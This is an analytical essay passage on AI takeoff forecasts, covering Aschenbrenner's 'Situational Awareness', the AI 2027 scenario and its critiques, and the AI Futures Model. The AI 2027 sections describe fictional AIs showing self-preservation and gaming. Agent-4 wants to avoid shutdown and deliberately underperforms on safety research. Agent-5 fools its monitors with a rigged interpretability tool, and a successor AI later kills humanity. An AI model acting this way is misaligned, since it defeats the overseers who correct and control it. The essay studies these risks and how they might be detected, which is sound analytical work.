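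"Situational Awareness" makes a stronger argument about the unevenness of AI progress. AI will not reach the human level at everything at once, so when it matches researchers at their hardest task, it will already be far better than they are at others, such as coding. The last obstacles might therefore delay the intelligence explosion but make it faster once it starts.

### Limits and diminishing returns

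Algorithms cannot improve forever. Aschenbrenner notes that a gain of 25 orders of magnitude would mean training a GPT-4-level model with fewer than about ten calculations, which is absurd. He thinks another five orders of magnitude are likely possible, since the previous decade produced about that many with methods that still look crude. Llama 3, for instance, used as much compute to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a difficult question. Human brains also learn from far less data than language models.

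His forecast needs room for about 7 OOMs of algorithmic gains after GPT-4, because he expects people to find about 2 before the explosion starts, in addition to the 5 during it. If all of the gains applied to a model like GPT-4, training one would take a single A100 a few hours. His forecast does not strictly require this, since some improvements work only at larger scale, but it shows how much better the algorithms would have to become. The brain suggests that such efficiency is possible, but not how long it would take to find.

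The final objection is that ideas get harder to find. The millions of AI researchers might only keep progress at its old rate, or might speed it up only briefly. According to Aschenbrenner, whether a software intelligence explosion can sustain itself depends on whether each tenfold gain makes the next one more or less than ten times harder.

Aschenbrenner estimates the answer from recent history, in which four years of progress at half an order of magnitude a year made algorithms 100 times as efficient. He thinks the relevant research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold over a similar period, from tens to hundreds of people. Keeping up the pace for another four years might take thousands, and 100 million automated researchers would be vastly more than that. He says it would be a strange coincidence if automation provided exactly enough labour to keep progress steady. This convincingly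 answers the first version of the objection, provided the automated researchers can do the work.

His answer to the second version uses the same figures. If algorithms become 100 times as efficient, the company can run 100 times as much automated research, while the next hundredfold gain requires only ten times as much. Each round therefore provides more research capacity than the next one needs, and progress accelerates. Even without this acceleration, he argues, the one-time jump from hundreds of researchers to 100 million could produce several orders of magnitude of progress before diminishing returns slowed it.

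In this calculation, he credits researchers with all of the discoveries. But by his own trend, training compute also grew about a hundredfold over the four years, and if compute for experiments grew similarly, it must have contributed. If the discoveries owed much to experiments, a larger workforce would achieve less than he assumes, especially in a year when labour grew about a millionfold and compute only about threefold. The shortage of compute and the difficulty of finding ideas are therefore harder to separate than his list suggests. His argument for rapid progress still holds, but his claim that progress would sustain itself is much less secure.

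### AIs that align their successors

*Situational Awareness* treats loss of control as one of several dangers. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner says he is not a "doomer" and that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about wars, new weapons of mass destruction, and dictatorships that AI could make permanent. He wants the United States to stay ahead of China and predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

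Still, the intelligence explosion makes control much harder. Human feedback, the training method in Cotra's scenario, fails when people cannot reliably judge an AI's work, such as a million lines of code in a language the AI has just invented. Over an ordinary decade, researchers would notice such failures one by one and improve their methods. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, they may have less than a year, during which the consequences of a failure go from embarrassing to catastrophic. The AIs may also stop reasoning in readable English, because other ways of thinking would be more efficient.

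By the end of the explosion, earlier AIs have designed the architecture and training of the superintelligence, so if it escapes control, the AI that takes over is a successor model. Aschenbrenner thinks the superintelligences might at some point "conspire to cut out the humans, whether suddenly or gradually", but he does not describe how this would happen.

His plan to prevent it also depends on AI. People would first align systems only somewhat smarter than they are, using expert reviewers, AI assistants that point out suspicious work, and tools for reading a model's internal state. Millions of these systems would then work out how to align the next generation, and so on up to superintelligence. The critical assumption is that people can tell whether the first automated researchers are honest. If people wrongly trust them, AIs with hidden goals would design the safety methods for their successors.

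*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since people need an aligned AI to find the solution and the solution to build an aligned AI. The proposed way out is to start with an imperfect solution and improve the AI and its alignment together. Aschenbrenner had some evidence that this could work. In an experiment at OpenAI, he and his colleagues used a small model to supervise a larger one, and the larger model outperformed its supervisor but fell short of its own full ability. He also mentions early work in which researchers planted bad behaviour in a model and safety training did not remove it.

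Safety research would also have to keep up with the rest of AI research. In Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the most frightening case is one where fast AI labour improves capabilities while safety work still depends on slow, scarce people. Carlsmith favours trying very hard to automate safety research. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that safety may be harder to automate because it is harder to measure, and wants companies to be ready to devote a large share of their compute to it. He had seen no company show much willingness to make such sacrifices.

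Aschenbrenner wants very high confidence in the safety methods before each further order of magnitude of AI progress. Yet he also expects companies to save time during the intelligence explosion by training only one or two large models, each several orders of magnitude beyond the last. That schedule would leave no intermediate models on which to test the methods. He says he is optimistic about the technical problem, but that people are "counting way too much on luck".

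### Assessments in 2025 and 2026

*Retrospective Book Review*, published in the newsletter AGI Friday in autumn 2025, found that the essay's predictions based on trend lines were holding up. GPT-4.5, a larger model with little unhobbling, had been disappointing, but o3, which reasons at length before answering, seemed at least as big an advance as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Agents that used a computer still mostly failed. The reviewer wondered whether Aschenbrenner would deserve credit if AI reached the predicted level through unhobbling alone. He would have been right about the date but partly wrong about how AI would get there, and an AI able to do research could start the feedback loop either way.

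The same reviewer called the plan for AIs to align their successors "a pretty dangerous telephone game", and thought that racing China made the plan less likely to succeed. The reviewer wrote little about the intelligence explosion, because they thought people could lose control even if the step from AGI to superintelligence took decades.

Later reviewers mostly found the technical forecasts more accurate than the political and commercial ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed by May 2026 and eight about politics and the economy as false. The confirmed predictions included the value of giving models more time to think and the growing shortage of electricity. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) rated three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that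 open-source models would fall behind, as clearly wrong.

Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence up to March 2026. The clearest miss was on revenue, which Aschenbrenner had predicted would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the best figure so far was $60 billion. One reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not bad.

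These scores deserve some caution. Claude did the substantive analysis for Harris, and Edison disclosed that AI had probably generated more than 30 per cent of the scorecard's text. A tally also counts a forecast about electricity the same as one about automated research. None of the graders could check the tenfold acceleration itself, which would not begin until 2028 or 2029 on Aschenbrenner's softer course.

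## AI 2027: automated research as the engine of takeover

Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year, but he did not describe how AIs might then take control. *AI 2027*, published ten months after his essay, shows how the research speedup could lead to a takeover. Its AIs speed up research until people can no longer follow it, and one of them takes advantage of this to design a successor that serves it.

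The fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. To stay ahead of them and of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, it focuses from late 2025 on building AIs that are good at AI research.

| Date | Leading model | What AI does | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5 |
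| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Does research engineering almost as well as the top human experts; each human researcher manages a team of copies | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does all the coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Runs most of the research; only the best human researchers still add anything | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | Dominates research; the authors date the first superhuman AI researcher to this month | 25 |
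| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Far outperforms the best human researchers | No figure |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Reaches superintelligence | No figure |

The last two rows follow the darker of the story's two endings. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 the AIs start to change those trends, and the forecast becomes much less certain. Over that year the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

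Agent-3 depends on two discoveries that copies of Agent-2 help make. One is a better way for an AI to learn from its own work. OpenBrain lets the model think for a long time, use tools and consult copies of itself. It keeps the best results, trains the model to reach them quickly, and repeats the process with the improved model. AlphaGo learned to beat the best human Go players in a similar way. By 2027 the models can also judge work that has no single right answer, so the method no longer needs a game score or a mathematical proof.

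The other discovery lets a model pass its thoughts back to itself as long lists of numbers instead of words. The lists could hold more than 1,000 times as much information, but people cannot read them. To the authors' knowledge, no leading company used such "neuralese" in its main models in 2025. AI 2027 says that if the first automated researchers still reasoned in mostly honest English, misaligned AIs would be much easier to notice and the story would be more hopeful.

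### Why 200,000 copies give a factor of four

In March 2027 OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its compute to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3. They do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a similar, fivefold speedup from automated coding. They asked what a company could do differently if code cost almost nothing, then guessed how much each change would help.

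| Change | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Giving the most urgent project far more chips for a time | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first change matters most. A team that normally gets a fifth of the company's chips would work only about 1.5 times as fast if it got all of them, because the chips would sit idle or do less important work while people wrote the next piece of code. If code were available almost at once, the same team with all the chips could work about five times as fast.

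Multiplying the middle of each range gives about 5.8, which is also AI 2027's combined estimate, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.4 to 10. The supplement rounds this down to 5, while the story uses 4. None of the gains in the table depends much on the exact number of coders, so another 200,000 copies would hardly help.

### The last human contribution

Once Agent-3 can do all the coding, OpenBrain uses it to build environments for training the skills Agent-3 still lacks. In one type of environment, a thousand copies share a few hundred chips and some research problems, and are scored on how impressive their results are. By June the multiplier is 10, and OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and spends a quarter of its compute on experiments.

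Most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute, and some slow the work down by interfering with their AI teams. The best ones still help with research taste and planning, but even their ideas are often useless because the AIs have already tested them, and the AIs reply with a report on a test from three weeks earlier. These researchers work in shifts around the clock to keep up, knowing that their labour will matter for only a few more months.

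*AI 2027* says that research would slow by half if these people left. Taken literally, this means that the AIs alone would have a multiplier of about 5, and that a small group of exhausted humans doubles it. This fits the scenario's treatment of taste as the hardest skill to automate. It also makes the next step more demanding, because within about three months Agent-4 has to replace the humans' contribution and also multiply the overall pace by five.

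### How compute holds Agent-4 back

In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. The copies think at roughly 50 times human speed, so each does a year of thinking every week. Algorithmic progress is also about 50 times as fast as normal.

These two figures imply that 300,000 superhuman researchers achieve only about as much in a year of their own thinking time as OpenBrain's human staff would have in an ordinary year. The copies think faster but the chips don't run any faster, so for each year of thought they get about a fiftieth of the computing power that people would have had for experiments in a year. Their numbers and better research taste only make up for that shortage.

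The amount of compute also affects how soon Agent-4 can exist. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that training it to hold ten human lifetimes' worth of knowledge takes 4 × 10²⁸ calculations, and that the training run lasts about three weeks on most of the project's chips. They assume the project has the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Their takeoff supplement gives OpenBrain only about 10 million in 2027. At the speed the footnote assumes for each chip, 10 million would take

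4 × 10²⁸ ÷ 4 × 10²¹ = 10⁷ seconds,

or nearly four months. If the smaller figure is right and nothing else changes, Agent-4 arrives around December instead of September. This would not prevent a takeover, but it shows how much the monthly dates depend on inputs that the story barely mentions.

### Four milestones and the time between them

The takeoff supplement covers the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, with two milestones in between, the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent AI researcher. An AI reaches the second of these when, measured in doublings of skill, its lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. The supplement defines superintelligence by a similar test that covers every cognitive task and compares the AI with the best professionals in each field.

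Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI, assuming the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. A simulation then shortens that time according to the progress multiplier, which rises as the AIs approach the next milestone.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast, with 80 per cent interval | Multiplier | Time for humans alone to reach the next milestone |
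|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed to be March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, with a 15 per cent chance of no gap |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

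The first gap is easy to check by hand. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 while the company crosses it, so a reasonable average is the geometric mean, the square root of 5 × 25, or about 11.2. Four years of human research then take

4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 0.36 years,

or a little over four months. The simulation's median is 0.3 years. The small difference probably comes from the 15 per cent of cases in which the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.

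The same shortcut gives about 0.24 years for the second gap and 0.13 years for the third, so the AIs finish the third gap's 95 years of human work in about seven weeks. The human-only time grows about fivefold from each gap to the next, while the average multiplier grows sevenfold and then ninefold. Each gap is shorter than the one before only because the multiplier grows faster than the human-only time.

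### Where the years come from

The four-year estimate combines several cases. There is a 25 per cent chance that the missing skills need only new training environments, which human engineers could build in about two years. There is a 30 per cent chance that these environments would need much more compute, so people would first have to find more efficient methods. There is another 30 per cent chance that the obstacle is scientific. For example, a good researcher may have to learn from much less data than a good coder, and people may have to invent new ways to train for that. Overcoming either of these last two obstacles would take about five years.

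AI 2027 calculates the 19 years by assuming diminishing returns, with each doubling of total research effort to date improving the AIs by a fixed factor. It counts 10 years of effort to reach an AI as good as the company's median researcher and 5 more to reach the superhuman AI researcher, so total effort grows by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is by definition twice as large, so total effort must grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which adds about 19 years.

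This result depends heavily on the 5-year estimate, which is a guess. If the earlier step took 10 years, total effort would double from 10 to 20 years and then have to quadruple to 80, so people would need 60 years instead of 19. With the same multipliers, the step would take AIs about nine months instead of three.

AI 2027 applies a similar rule to the last gap, a jump about 1.5 times as large. It argues that an AI so good at research would need only modest further improvement to master other fields. The middle values give about 80 years, and the simulation gives 95.

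These estimates depend on a number that economists and AI forecasters call *r*, which here means how many times the AIs' research ability doubles when total research effort doubles once. If *r* stays above 1, each improvement comes sooner than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a value of about 4. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model they adapt, used 2 in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI think the need for experiments and data probably puts *r* near or below 1. Any software intelligence explosion would then fade before making algorithms ten times as efficient.

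AI 2027 justifies its higher number by pointing to abilities that older methods could not have produced with any amount of compute. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. That measure misses abilities the old algorithm could never reach, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could never play as well as the best chess program, however long he studied. The point is sound, but it does not yield a number, so the choice of 4 instead of 2 still rests on intuition.

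### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. One was to list separate improvements, as they had done for the superhuman coder. This gave a multiplier of 417, which felt too high to them, and they gave it little weight.

The second method starts with human staff who work 30 times as fast. Since their chips stay the same, they have a thirtieth of the usual compute for each hour of work. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that losing 90 per cent of their compute would slow them to 60 per cent of their normal speed. AI 2027 lowers this to 40 per cent, because research at the leading companies uses more compute, and extends the estimate to 22 per cent for a thirtyfold cut. Staff working at 22 per cent of 30 times normal speed would be about 7 times as fast as usual.

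AI 2027's formula gives 26 per cent, which would make this factor nearly 8 rather than 7. The earlier adjustment to the poll's figure matters much more, because the original 60 per cent would have made the factor about 14. AI 2027 multiplies 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. It then reduces the product to 26 because copies of one AI lack diversity.

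The third method uses an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated how much faster overall AI progress would be with 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20, with a typical value of 5. The method doubles this value, because the survey covered compute as well as algorithms, and multiplies it by 2.5 to account for better researchers, which gives about 24.

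The agreement between 24 and 26 gives less support to either estimate because both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from the authors' informal survey of eight friends. The higher multipliers also depend on this survey, whose respondents thought that better research taste alone would make a company of the best researchers 3.25 times as productive as one of median researchers. Applying that factor twice gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The final figure of 2,000 is a rough extrapolation from there.

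### How uncertain the forecast is

Going by the medians, superintelligence would follow the superhuman coder after about a year, but the intervals are very wide. For the 95-year gap, the 80 per cent interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years of human research, though the authors think the upper end is probably too high. With AI's help, closing the same gap could take from a few days to more than a century.

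AI 2027 also includes estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. They expected the first gap to take 0.55 years instead of 0.3, and the second to take one year instead of 0.3. They still expected research automation to lead to very rapid progress.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They believe this is true of any takeoff forecast, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. The forecast also left out growth in training and experiment compute, which would make takeoff faster, and treated the multipliers as known. The supplement is most useful for showing which assumptions the story needs, but offers little independent evidence that the story will come true.

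### Each model helps build the next

Research automation also determines which AI takes over. Cotra's Alex, which people trained, could seize power itself. In *AI 2027*, each model does more than the last to build its successor, and human control weakens at every step.

Agent-1 helps produce the training data for Agent-2, whose copies then develop the methods behind Agent-3. Agent-3 helps train, test and supervise Agent-4. Supervision becomes harder with each generation because the new model is more capable than its supervisor. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so they rely on Agent-2 for help. Later, Agent-3 cannot understand Agent-4's neuralese.

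The models' goals also drift. Agent-2 mostly follows OpenBrain's written goals and rules, although it tends to flatter people. Agent-3 is honest only where its training could check its answers. It isn't plotting against the company and tries to give Agent-4 the right goals, but it fails, largely because, like the human staff, it cannot reliably tell real success from apparent success. OpenBrain has also trained it heavily on making AIs more capable and hardly at all on making them safe.

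Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more training, most of which rewards it for completing difficult tasks. It ends up wanting to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It also understands that OpenBrain wants something else. AI 2027 describes this as a best guess about one possible outcome, and says it is quite plausible that such an AI would care about people to some extent.

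Agent-4 might try to escape onto other computers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is less likely, because someone would eventually notice and Agent-4 already has a better option, which is to seem trustworthy enough that OpenBrain lets it design Agent-5. Agent-4 therefore keeps up its ordinary work and holds back only on the small part of safety research that might expose it or correct its goals.

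Agent-4 then faces its own alignment problem, because it must make sure Agent-5 will serve it. It is a better and faster researcher than the people who tried to align Agent-4, has hundreds of thousands of copies, and can build copies of itself into the new design. Research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 also looks much like research on making Agent-5 follow the company's rules, so Agent-4 can do most of it openly.

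OpenBrain discovers Agent-4's plot through two kinds of evidence. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that read the model's internal state also detect thoughts about deception and takeover that its work doesn't explain. Neither result is conclusive, and the tools often raise false alarms. The more hopeful ending depends on this discovery, but Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that it is very plausible that a real company would miss such a plot.

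### Automated research in the two endings

The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. DeepCent is two months behind, and the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it in one ending and 6–4 against in the other.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and continues. 300,000 copies of Agent-4, running at 60 times human speed, work on how to control their successor. The company has perhaps ten human alignment researchers on the project, assisted by copies of Agent-3 that they cannot fully trust. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, without trying to work out exactly what its own values are.

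OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November. The older models are supposed to monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are far less capable, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system, and it builds a tool for inspecting AI minds that passes every test but always reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. By December it is advising senior politicians and military leaders, who find it more useful than any human adviser.

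Agent-5 later works with a misaligned Chinese AI to design Consensus-1, a system that serves both of them. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. AIs therefore designed both the successor model that wins control, Agent-5, and the one that later uses that control, Consensus-1.

The slowdown ending also relies on automated research, but people insist on being able to understand it. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate, so they have to exchange messages in English. It brings in several dozen outside alignment experts, who question isolated copies about their past work. The copies' contradictory answers give the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

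OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which has to reason in English. According to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70 by then, while Safer-1 speeds it up by only 20. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same, but people can read its reasoning and would notice a plot. They use what they read to improve the training. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and has readable reasoning.

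Even this slower course is fast. Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200 in February 2028, and Safer-4 becomes superintelligent in April, four months after Agent-5 does in the race ending. AIs still do all the coding and most of the thinking, while people read reports, argue about whether the safety evidence is convincing, and decide what to do next.

The slowdown also brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because people cannot read Safer-3's thoughts and depend on Safer-2 to do so. AIs then write most of Safer-4's safety tests and most of the argument that it is safe. The alignment team knows that it would discover any mistake too late. In this ending it has made none, and OpenBrain's leaders stay in control. That outcome requires Safer-2 to be aligned, because every later model inherits its judgment.

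The escape from Agent-4 has a further weakness. AI 2027 mentions in a footnote that OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, since people working without AI could hardly keep up. The company removes the neuralese and adds other precautions, but it still lets Agent-4 help build a new model despite suspecting it of planning to corrupt its successor. AI 2027 presents this ending as the most likely way for people to keep control from a bad starting point, but does not recommend it as a plan.

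### Why the story is set in 2027

The takeoff supplement assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A separate timelines supplement tries to show that this date is plausible by extending METR's time horizon trend and adding estimates of the differences between METR's tasks and real work. *AI 2027* argues that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 an AI could succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person years. In the story this is enough for a superhuman coder, though the authors are very unsure what horizon such an AI would need.

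AI 2027 treats 2027 as the modal, or most likely, year, but its forecasters' medians were later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. These views are consistent because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still spread most of the remaining 80 per cent over the years after 2029.

Careful readers could tell from the start that *AI 2027* was not a firm prediction. A footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland described the scenario as something like their mode, and Alexander subtitled *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the scenario looks like a firm prediction because its title includes a year and it tells the story month by month. In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the page to prevent misunderstandings.

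The date of the superhuman coder also affects the pace of later milestones. AI 2027 says that if coding proved harder to automate than assumed, the later milestones would probably be harder too. Someone who moves the superhuman coder to 2030 should therefore also expect a longer gap before superintelligence, rather than simply moving it to 2031.

### titotal's critique of the timelines model

A physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the timelines supplement in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One of the main objections concerned the way the model extends METR's trend. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, the one after that 3.24, and so on. All the doublings together add up to

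4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

however many there are. The horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. titotal argued that this curve builds an early date into the model, and that neither METR's data nor the authors' arguments justified it. The critique also pointed out that a widely shared graph did not show a curve the model had produced.

Lifland accepted some of the corrections but defended the general shape of the curve. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks, while a horizon that doubles at a steady rate always remains finite, so the growth must speed up at some point. This is a good reason to include such a curve, but it does not show that the acceleration had already begun in 2025 or that 10 per cent is the right rate.

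*AI 2027* now includes two corrections. In July 2025 the authors reported model changes that moved the median 1.5 years later, although they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced the graph, saying they had made a mistake in generating the original curve. The AI Futures Project published a new model of timelines and takeoff the same month. The scenario depends on a superhuman coder but not on this method of predicting when one will arrive, so titotal's objections weaken the case for 2027 much more than the case for a fast takeoff.

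### What else would have to go right

The newsletter Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* examines the story's wider requirements, the first being that AI must enormously speed up its own development. It uses a multiplier of 2,500 for the arrival of superintelligence, compared with the supplement's 2,000. It suggests one way to reach this figure, through four improvements that would each be remarkable: choose experiments that are 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that ruin half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the compute. Multiplied together, these give 10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500.

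AI would also have to become well-rounded. Models can solve hard programming puzzles but still struggle with messy everyday work. For example, they read medical images better than the average radiologist but cannot do a radiologist's job. Lifland replied that large coding projects already require the kind of judgment that models lack, such as choosing an approach or noticing that it is failing. He expects AIs that learn this judgment for programming to be able to use it elsewhere. Second Thoughts notes that these skills might be hard to learn from coding, or might not transfer. Either problem would make research harder to automate, and the second would also delay superintelligence in other fields.

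Third, nearly all of this must happen inside the company. Waymo has spent two decades improving its self-driving cars, partly by finding problems that no one had foreseen. For example, when it rented a parking lot beside apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars began honking at one another at night. OpenBrain's AIs have no time to learn from many such surprises, yet by the end of 2027 they outperform people at politics, business and science.

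AI 2027 partly allows for this. OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and Kokotajlo and Lifland concede in a footnote that some humans remain better than Agent-5 at niche skills for a short time, because it has only a few months' experience in most professions. In other skills, they expect its exceptional reasoning and fast learning to make up for the lack of experience. Waymo's experience is a stronger objection to superhuman skill in the outside world than to research automation, since an AI company can test a new algorithm on its own chips.

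People would also have to start the process without much help from AI. Second Thoughts argues that automating 80 per cent of an engineer's work would not come close to making research five times as fast, because progress also needs compute and data. The takeoff supplement answers part of this objection by assuming that AI automates all the coding and that most of the gain then comes from using chips better. But human researchers would still have to analyse results and choose the next experiments several times as fast, and Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this might slow research earlier than they expect.

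Finally, the scenario requires that no unexpected obstacle cause a long delay. Second Thoughts cites Hofstadter's law, which holds that everything takes longer than expected, even when one allows for the law. Kokotajlo replied that this merely restates the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. The timelines model allows for unforeseen delays, and Second Thoughts leaves open whether the allowance is large enough.

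## AI 2040 and the revised forecasts of AI 2027's authors

By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had concluded that its timelines model for *AI 2027* exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Its new model had smaller early speedups and put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. During 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier again, and by November it once more expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published between these revisions, describes how governments could delay superintelligence by ten years.

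### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced *AI 2027*'s separate timelines and takeoff models with the AI Futures Model, which applies the same formulas to the whole period. Only some of its settings are based on data, and the rest are the forecasters' guesses, which readers can change on a website.

The model runs through a loop:

1. Human and AI coders turn research ideas into experiments, as far as the supply of chips allows.
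2. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
3. The results make the company's algorithms more efficient, though each further gain takes more research than the last.
4. Better algorithms and more training compute together raise effective compute, the quantity Aschenbrenner also used.
5. With more effective compute, the company gets AIs that code better and have better taste, and these speed up the next round.

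Compute and the number of human researchers are inputs from outside the loop. The forecasters see a significant chance that both will soon grow more slowly, because chip production, investment, energy and recruitment have limits.

The forecasters use METR's time horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo says he is nervous about relying so heavily on the trend. He does not know whether an AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on month-long tasks would be good enough, or whether the tasks would have to take a person 100 years.

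The shape of the trend matters as much as the threshold. In the new model, as in the old one, each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. With Kokotajlo's other settings, this puts the arrival of an automated coder in 2029. If he assumes steady doublings instead, the date moves to 2034. If those doublings come at the faster pace of recent years, about one every four months, the date is 2030.

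The AI Futures Project considered other forecasting methods and thought them worse. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 when they were asked about machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 when asked about automating every occupation. The revenue of leading AI companies was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this extrapolation some weight, but fast-growing industries have always levelled off eventually, and nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to a given level of AI ability.

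The project also changed its milestones, which makes old and new dates hard to compare. Under the new definitions, an automated coder only has to do as much as the company's human coders could do without AI, whereas *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder needed a thirtyfold advantage in both speed and numbers. The standard for a superhuman AI researcher is also lower, since the AI only has to match a staff whose researchers are all as good as the company's best.

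### Why full coding automation moved back

With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in September 2028 if the time horizon doubled at a steady rate, and in January 2027 if each doubling was easier than the last. The new model puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the gap of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 into four parts.

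| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New settings, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Compute and human staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of a company's research, the efficiency of the company's algorithms would grow twice as fast for ever. In reality, the company would reach the harder discoveries sooner, and some of the extra research would only make up for the added difficulty. The forecasters say they had not realised they were assuming otherwise.

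The rest of the two years comes from how the old model estimated the speedup between present AIs and the superhuman coder. It assumed that a company halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would have half of the final speedup on a logarithmic scale. If the final speedup is 5, the halfway value is the square root of 5, or about 2.2. The new model gives lower values for this intermediate period. A bug in the old model caused about half of the difference, and the other half came from an interpolation method that the forecasters now consider too optimistic.

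Early speedups also compound, so when the forecasters reduced them, they delayed every later one.

The last row of the table shows the team moving closer to the view of critics such as Erdil and Barnett, who had stressed the need for experiments. *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast allowed for scarce compute, but its timelines model included only labour.

Very little of the five-year delay came from new evidence. METR's 80 per cent horizon had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted, which accounts for 0.6 years. The other corrections mostly concern assumptions that the team could have examined in April 2025. These corrections make the new model more credible than the old one, but they are also a reason to expect further errors.

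With Lifland's settings, the model's forecast for full coding automation was late 2030, but he set his own median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had adjusted the old model's forecast in the same way, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had. He gave a 10 per cent chance that full coding automation would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would take until after 2085.

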